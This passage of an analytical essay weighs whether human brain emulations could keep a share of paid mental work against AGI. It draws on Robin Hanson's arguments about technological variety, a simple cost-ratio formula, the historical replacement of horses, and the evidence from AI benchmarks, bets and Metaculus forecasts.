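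AGI could also help ems use tools made for AGIs, since a system that can port half a million lines of code in days could probably write the adapter an em would need. Lock-in would then give little protection to either side, and the employer would go back to comparing what each mind costs to run.

Ems wouldn't do well in that comparison if AGIs could already do most mental work cheaply, so people would need another reason to build them. The Allen Institute mentions research on brain diseases, safer drug testing and ideas for more efficient AI. None of these requires an em to hold a job. Some people would also want to be emulated to outlive their bodies, and might pay for the hardware out of their savings. There could be a great many such ems, using a large share of the world's computers, while AGIs did nearly all the paid work.

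## Whether one technology would take nearly all the work

To do nearly all paid mental work, AGIs would have to be cheaper than ems at nearly every task, which is much harder than being cheaper on average. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that new technologies often lack such a broad advantage. He thinks an old technology survives when the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies between uses.

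### Asphalt, walking and horses

In some of Hanson's examples, the newer technology has taken nearly all the work. Asphalt carries the great majority of vehicle miles, though gravel still covers a lot of road, and air conditioning has mostly replaced fans and thick walls in rich, hot places. In others, the older technology has kept a large share. People still walk although they have cars, trains and planes. Builders still use wood as well as steel, and about half the world's people live outside cities, ten thousand years after cities first appeared.

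Walking survives because trips differ so much. A car is far better for a trip of 50 miles but useless for crossing a room. Hanson adds that variety within each technology matters too. His example is that technologies whose names start with A and those that start with G are unlikely to drive each other out, because each group is so mixed. Mental work is extremely varied, and so are people and software, so he expects the losing side to keep some of the work for a long time. He cites manual work as a precedent, since machines have taken it over steadily for a very long time, but no single general machine took all of it at once.

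These examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, because Hanson doesn't measure the advantage or how much it varied in any of them. Without those measurements, a reader who knows the outcome can easily conclude that asphalt's advantage must have been uniform.

Horses are a harder case for him. Their work was varied, since they ploughed, hauled, carried riders and turned machinery in very different places. Yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. The American economy roughly quadrupled in that time, so horses lost most of their work in about two economic doublings.

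Horses fit the theory only if the advantage of engines was large compared with how much it varied from job to job. That is plausible, because a horse has to be fed every day whether or not it works, which made it more expensive than an engine for nearly every job. Horses mostly kept the jobs for which people specifically wanted a horse, such as racing. Ems are more like horses than like walking. Walking costs almost nothing because the walker is already there, whereas someone has to rent hardware before an em can do anything.

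Hanson accepts that a uniform handicap can outweigh variety. He thinks biological humans might quickly lose most of their work because their slow hardware holds them back in every job. Ems don't have that handicap. But if they need far more computing than AGI for almost everything, they have a uniform handicap too, and by Hanson's reasoning variety may not be enough to keep them in work.

### A formula for the ems' share

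A simple formula, which is not Hanson's, makes the argument more precise. For each task, divide the em's cost by the AGI's cost and take the natural logarithm. The result is 0 if the two cost the same, about 2.3 if the AGI is ten times cheaper, and about −2.3 if the em is ten times cheaper. Weight each task by what employers pay for it, and suppose that the results follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Ems get the tasks for which the result is below zero:

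ems' share = Φ(−μ/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| AGI's average advantage divided by its spread (μ/σ) | Ems' share of the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

If the AGI is ten times cheaper on the typical task, ems keep 10 percent of the work when one standard deviation in the cost ratio across tasks is a factor of about 6. If the AGI is a thousand times cheaper, ems keep the same share when one standard deviation is a factor of about 220. The earlier estimates of the cost ratio for writing a memo ranged from near 1 to more than a million, so they are consistent with almost any division of the work.

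The formula can also show how long ems would last. If ems and AGIs start out equal and the AGIs' average advantage grows by 0.1σ each time the economy doubles, the ems' share falls to 2.3 percent after 20 doublings. If the advantage grows by 1σ per doubling, the share falls that far in only two doublings, about as long as horses took to lose most of their work. Twenty doublings take three centuries if the economy doubles every 15 years, but less than two years if it doubles every month.

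The bell curve could be badly wrong at the extremes. If there is 10 percent of the work that AGIs can't do at all, ems keep at least that 10 percent, however cheaply AGIs do the rest.

The formula also keeps the weights fixed, but employers spend less on a task when it gets cheaper unless they buy more of it. Suppose ems keep work that used to earn $16 of every $100 in pay, and AGIs do the other $84 worth for $8.40. If employers buy the same amount of everything, ems receive about two-thirds of the pay. But employers would probably buy much more of what AGIs do, which is why workers' share of income goes to zero in Restrepo's (2025) model.

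### One big innovation or many small ones

Hanson observes that technologies that win almost everything more often arrive all at once, from one or a few key innovations. His case for ems therefore depends on AGI not arriving that way. He grants that AGI could take most jobs from ems if one team found an insight that let it quickly build a system much better than everything else at almost all mental tasks. But he thinks this so unlikely that only a small minority of people should spend time on it.

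Hanson has argued about this for years with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI to become powerful very fast and in one place, a scenario known as "foom". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson argued against foom with evidence that progress usually isn't "lumpy", his word for progress that comes largely in a few big steps. In every field, the most-cited academic papers receive a fairly small fraction of all citations. Locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total gain. Hanson admitted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, was a lump, but he didn't think it was out of line with the previous 70 years of computing.

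The citation evidence is weak because citations don't measure how much a paper improved anything. The locomotive record is better evidence because it measures performance. But a locomotive does only one job, so its record can't show whether one advance might help with thousands of jobs at once.

Hanson said that evidence of important design differences between human brains and those of other primates could change his mind. He reads the research as showing that people got language and culture from several modest changes to the brain, which supports his view that innovations are small. But if a few modest changes were enough to set humans so far apart from other primates, an AI might not need a large innovation to take most of the work from ems.

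### One design, many skills

Hanson assumes that progress comes in small steps and that each step helps with only some tasks. Large language models fit the first assumption better than the second. When developers train a larger model on more data, it usually gets better at translation, programming and law together. Such steps raise μ without necessarily raising σ, so the ems' share could collapse even without a dramatic discovery.

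Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, expects AI to outcompete ems. When Colbourn (2023), in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, asked Effective Altruism Forum readers why they thought AI would turn out well, Barnett answered that AI would improve at virtually everything, but without any sudden jump much bigger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Another reader, Andy McKenzie, asked whether upgraded ems could compete. Barnett didn't expect them to, because AIs would already be better than humans at almost any cognitive task by the time anyone could simulate a human brain. He also thought software would be easier to improve than emulation technology. So someone can agree with Hanson about foom and still expect ems to lose.

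McKenzie agreed that AGI would probably come first. But he thought many people would fear AIs taking over and would put a lot of effort into making ems competitive at things like judgment, perhaps with help from regulation. This could happen, but employers would then be hiring ems for political reasons, and if ems needed regulation to stay in work, they would have lost to AGI on cost.

In another scenario that Colbourn quotes, Barnett imagines AI and robots raising their share of economic output from 10 percent to nearly all in one to ten years, while growth speeds up at least tenfold. If growth rose from 3 to 30 percent a year, the economy would double fewer than four times in ten years. For AGIs to go from 10 to 97.7 percent of the work in that time, their average advantage would have to grow by almost 0.9σ per doubling, which is close to the rate at which engines replaced horses.

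Small improvements in a technology can also shift a lot of work to it at once. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how programmers found in late 2025 that they could leave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to do long projects alone. Wiblin knows of no breakthrough that explains this. More data and computing had made mistakes at each step rare enough for the model to finish such projects. Suppose a project has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of these projects. At 99.9 percent it finishes 90 percent of them, and an employer might hand over all of that work within a few months.

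Wiblin's preferred measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 40 standard tests in many fields. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024. It has risen two to three times faster since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length were released, though Wiblin notes that other ways of analysing the data show less acceleration.

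A single score summarizes models well only if models that do better on one test tend to do better on the others. That pattern would suggest that much of the improvement has a common cause, contrary to Hanson's picture of many separate tools. But an average can also rise while some skills hardly change, and benchmarks mostly contain tasks with checkable answers. The index is therefore much better evidence about μ on such tasks than about σ across all paid work.

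### Messy work

The best reply on Hanson's side is that AI has improved very unevenly. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, measures how long the tasks that a model can complete half the time would take a human professional. According to Wiblin, by July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. But these were clearly specified software tasks. A computer can test the answers automatically, so developers can train models by rewarding answers that pass.

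Success varies widely between tasks even within this favourable field. METR's rule of thumb is that when a model succeeds at half of all attempts, it completes about a third of the tasks every time, a third sometimes and a third never. More attempts would help with the tasks it sometimes completes, but an employer would still need someone else for the tasks it never completes.

Models do worse at complex work in the real world. Wiblin describes trials in which AIs struggled to run simulated vending machines, a real café and a real shop, where they had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. If models improve fastest where feedback is fast, μ and σ could rise together. If both doubled, the ems' share wouldn't change.

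METR's comparison also uses people who are new to the program they have to change. Wiblin thinks someone who knew the program well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases. An em copied from that person would start with the same knowledge, so it might be a much stronger competitor than METR's results imply.

However, a system that can't run a shop may not be an AGI yet. The difficulty of messy work is a good reason to expect AGI later, but it helps ems only if it lasts until somebody can build them. Wiblin counts this difficulty among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* mostly expected American output, productivity and labour force participation to stay close to their historical trends. They gave a 14 percent chance to exceptionally rapid progress, which they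 thought could greatly reduce participation.

### Software nobody has invented yet

In Hanson's 2017 polls, most people who expected human-like software to lose thought that entirely new kinds of software would win. Hanson replied that a new kind would start at a disadvantage, because nobody would have invested in it or fitted other systems to it. He suspected that people just believed the space of possible software was huge and full of undiscovered kinds.

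That belief may be a better argument than he allows. He claims only that human-like software is at least as likely as any of its known competitors to have winning descendants. If one kind of software takes all the work and every kind has the same chance of winning, human-like software has a 10 percent chance against nine competitors and a 1 percent chance against 99. His claim can therefore be true even if human-like software is almost certain to lose.

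The arithmetic is the same if the ten kinds divide the work. An em gets a task only if it is cheaper than all nine rivals. If all ten are equally likely to be the cheapest, ems get 10 percent of the tasks. Hanson treats variety within artificial software as a reason for ems to last. But variety can also reduce their share of the work, because where one kind of software is weak, an employer can use another. Adding rivals raises the cheapest rival's average advantage over ems and usually makes that advantage vary less from task to task.

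But a vast space of designs helps only if someone can search it. Most possible programs are useless, and someone has to find the good ones and pay to develop them. When announcing a bet about AGI, Hanson gave a version of his legacy argument, saying that modifying a system as intricately adapted as the human mind usually makes more sense than starting again. A designer could also start with an em and explore variations on it, so some of the undiscovered software might be derived from brains.

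A reader on Overcoming Bias objected that planes are not simulated birds and submarines are not simulated fish. Another replied that people used carrier pigeons for thousands of years before they had planes, and horses before they had cars. People do often use what evolution has made before they can design something better, but planes now carry the mail. Pigeons stayed in use for so long because nobody could build a plane, so the comparison supports the case for ems mainly if they arrive before AGI.

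### How many doublings ems might have

Hanson has estimated how long ems would have before AGI if they came first. Some people had told him that AGI would follow within hours, which would make a book about ems pointless. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, he starts from an estimate that ordinary AI research, at past rates, would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so it would double 20 times in three centuries. If ems arrived halfway through that period, ten doublings would remain.

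An em economy might double every month, so those ten doublings could take only ten months. But Hanson expects typical ems to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling, so they would experience the period as at least a thousand years.

The main objection is that ems could do the remaining AI research extremely fast. If a million ems each thought a million times faster than a person and were 100 times as good as the average researcher, they would do 100 billion times as much work as a thousand ordinary researchers. They would finish three centuries of that group's research in a tenth of a second.

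Hanson answers that a million ems at that speed would cost at least as much as a trillion at human speed. If AI research employed 1 percent of all workers, the workforce would have to be equivalent to 100 trillion people. Growing to that size from 8 billion would take almost 14 doublings, so ems would have had a long era before they could afford the project. He also expects fast researchers to speed up most other fields, which would make the economy double sooner.

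He adds that research progress sometimes grows only with the square root of the number of researchers. This wouldn't be enough by itself, so the argument from cost is the one that matters. The square root of 100 billion is about 316,000, and at 316,000 times the usual speed, three centuries of research would still take only about eight hours.

Hanson allows that studying ems might speed up AI research, but by less than a factor of two. Slower hardware progress would slow that research. Growth that comes from making more ems instead of from innovation would also slow it, and could stretch the ten doublings to twenty.

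The weakest part is the starting estimate of two to four centuries. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) notes Scott Alexander's complaint that Hanson had rejected surveys made with tested methods in favour of informal ones that fitted his view better. A later comment on Hanson's post says it has "aged badly", which seems fair given how much AI has improved since. If AGI comes first, ems start behind it. If the ratio μ/σ has already reached 2 when ems arrive, they get 2.3 percent of the work from the first day, rather than declining to that share over many doublings.

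### Bets and forecasts

In his book, Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that its analysis would usefully describe the future, or 30 percent if his main assumptions held. About three years later, in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised the unconditional figure to 80 percent. When a reader asked what had changed, he cited his new theoretical arguments about variation and about how brains and software differ.

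Hanson's 80 percent applies to the claim that, within D economic doublings after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, there will be a period when ems earn more than X percent of world income and the book is a useful guide. He left D and X open in the post, though he suggested in the comments that D should be below ten. He also wrote that the book would still be relevant if ems earned only 10 percent of world income soon after they appeared. His claim could therefore be true even if AGIs did most of the work, so the 80 percent is not a forecast that ems will beat AGI. The claim also has no calendar date, so it could take centuries to settle.

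One commenter offered to bet that the wages of ems, which he defined as uploads of specific people who keep their memories and personalities, would never reach 10 percent of the world's output. He wanted to limit the bet to ten doublings or ten years, whichever was shorter, because he expected AI to cause a lot of growth before ems existed.

Hanson made a bet with Joshua Fox at even odds. They will settle it when non-biological minds of at least human level first control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computers. If minds based on emulations then control more computing power than other AGIs do, Fox pays Hanson the current value of $3,000 invested in an S&P 500 fund when they made the bet. Otherwise Hanson pays Fox the same amount. They will classify a hybrid by whether it is closer to an emulation of one particular brain's connections or to the general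 algorithms that appear in AI journals.

This bet counts computing power, which favors less efficient minds. If ems did only 1 percent of the work but needed 1,000 times as much computing per task as AGIs, they would control about 91 percent of the computing power, and Hanson would win. But in a competitive market, employers would have little reason to buy so much hardware for ems.

Hanson and Barnett have bet on whether ems will come before "de novo" AGI, which is AGI built from scratch. Barnett put the question to forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines people's predictions, in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In October 2024, 71 forecasters together gave Hanson a 3 percent chance. They also gave him a 1 percent chance of winning another bet, that GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025.

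Later forecasts on similar questions are even lower. Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) stood at 1 percent in October 2025, with 434 forecasters. Under the terms given in Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, the emulated human must be lasting and sane, and must come before any other digital mind that matches most or all core human cognitive abilities. If neither exists by 2060, the question has no winner.

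That deadline makes the 1 percent less informative than it looks. In October 2025, forecasters on the same site put the first full emulation of a human brain in 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. If ems arrived in 2073 and AGI in 2150, ems would have come first, but the deadline would exclude that outcome. The question mostly covers futures in which AGI comes early. It is also only about which comes first, and ems could come second and still get some of the work.

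A few forecasters have also guessed how many ems there would be. On a Metaculus question listed beside one by Aldred (2024), the median forecast was 375,000 digital people five years after AGI, if there are any. Only 35 people had answered, and their forecasts ranged from 659 to 377 million. On another Metaculus question, the median forecast was that at most 74,900 humans would be uploaded in any five-year period, if anyone emulates a whole human brain by 2100. A small number of uploaded humans wouldn't limit how much work ems could do, because an employer could run a million copies of one good contract lawyer.
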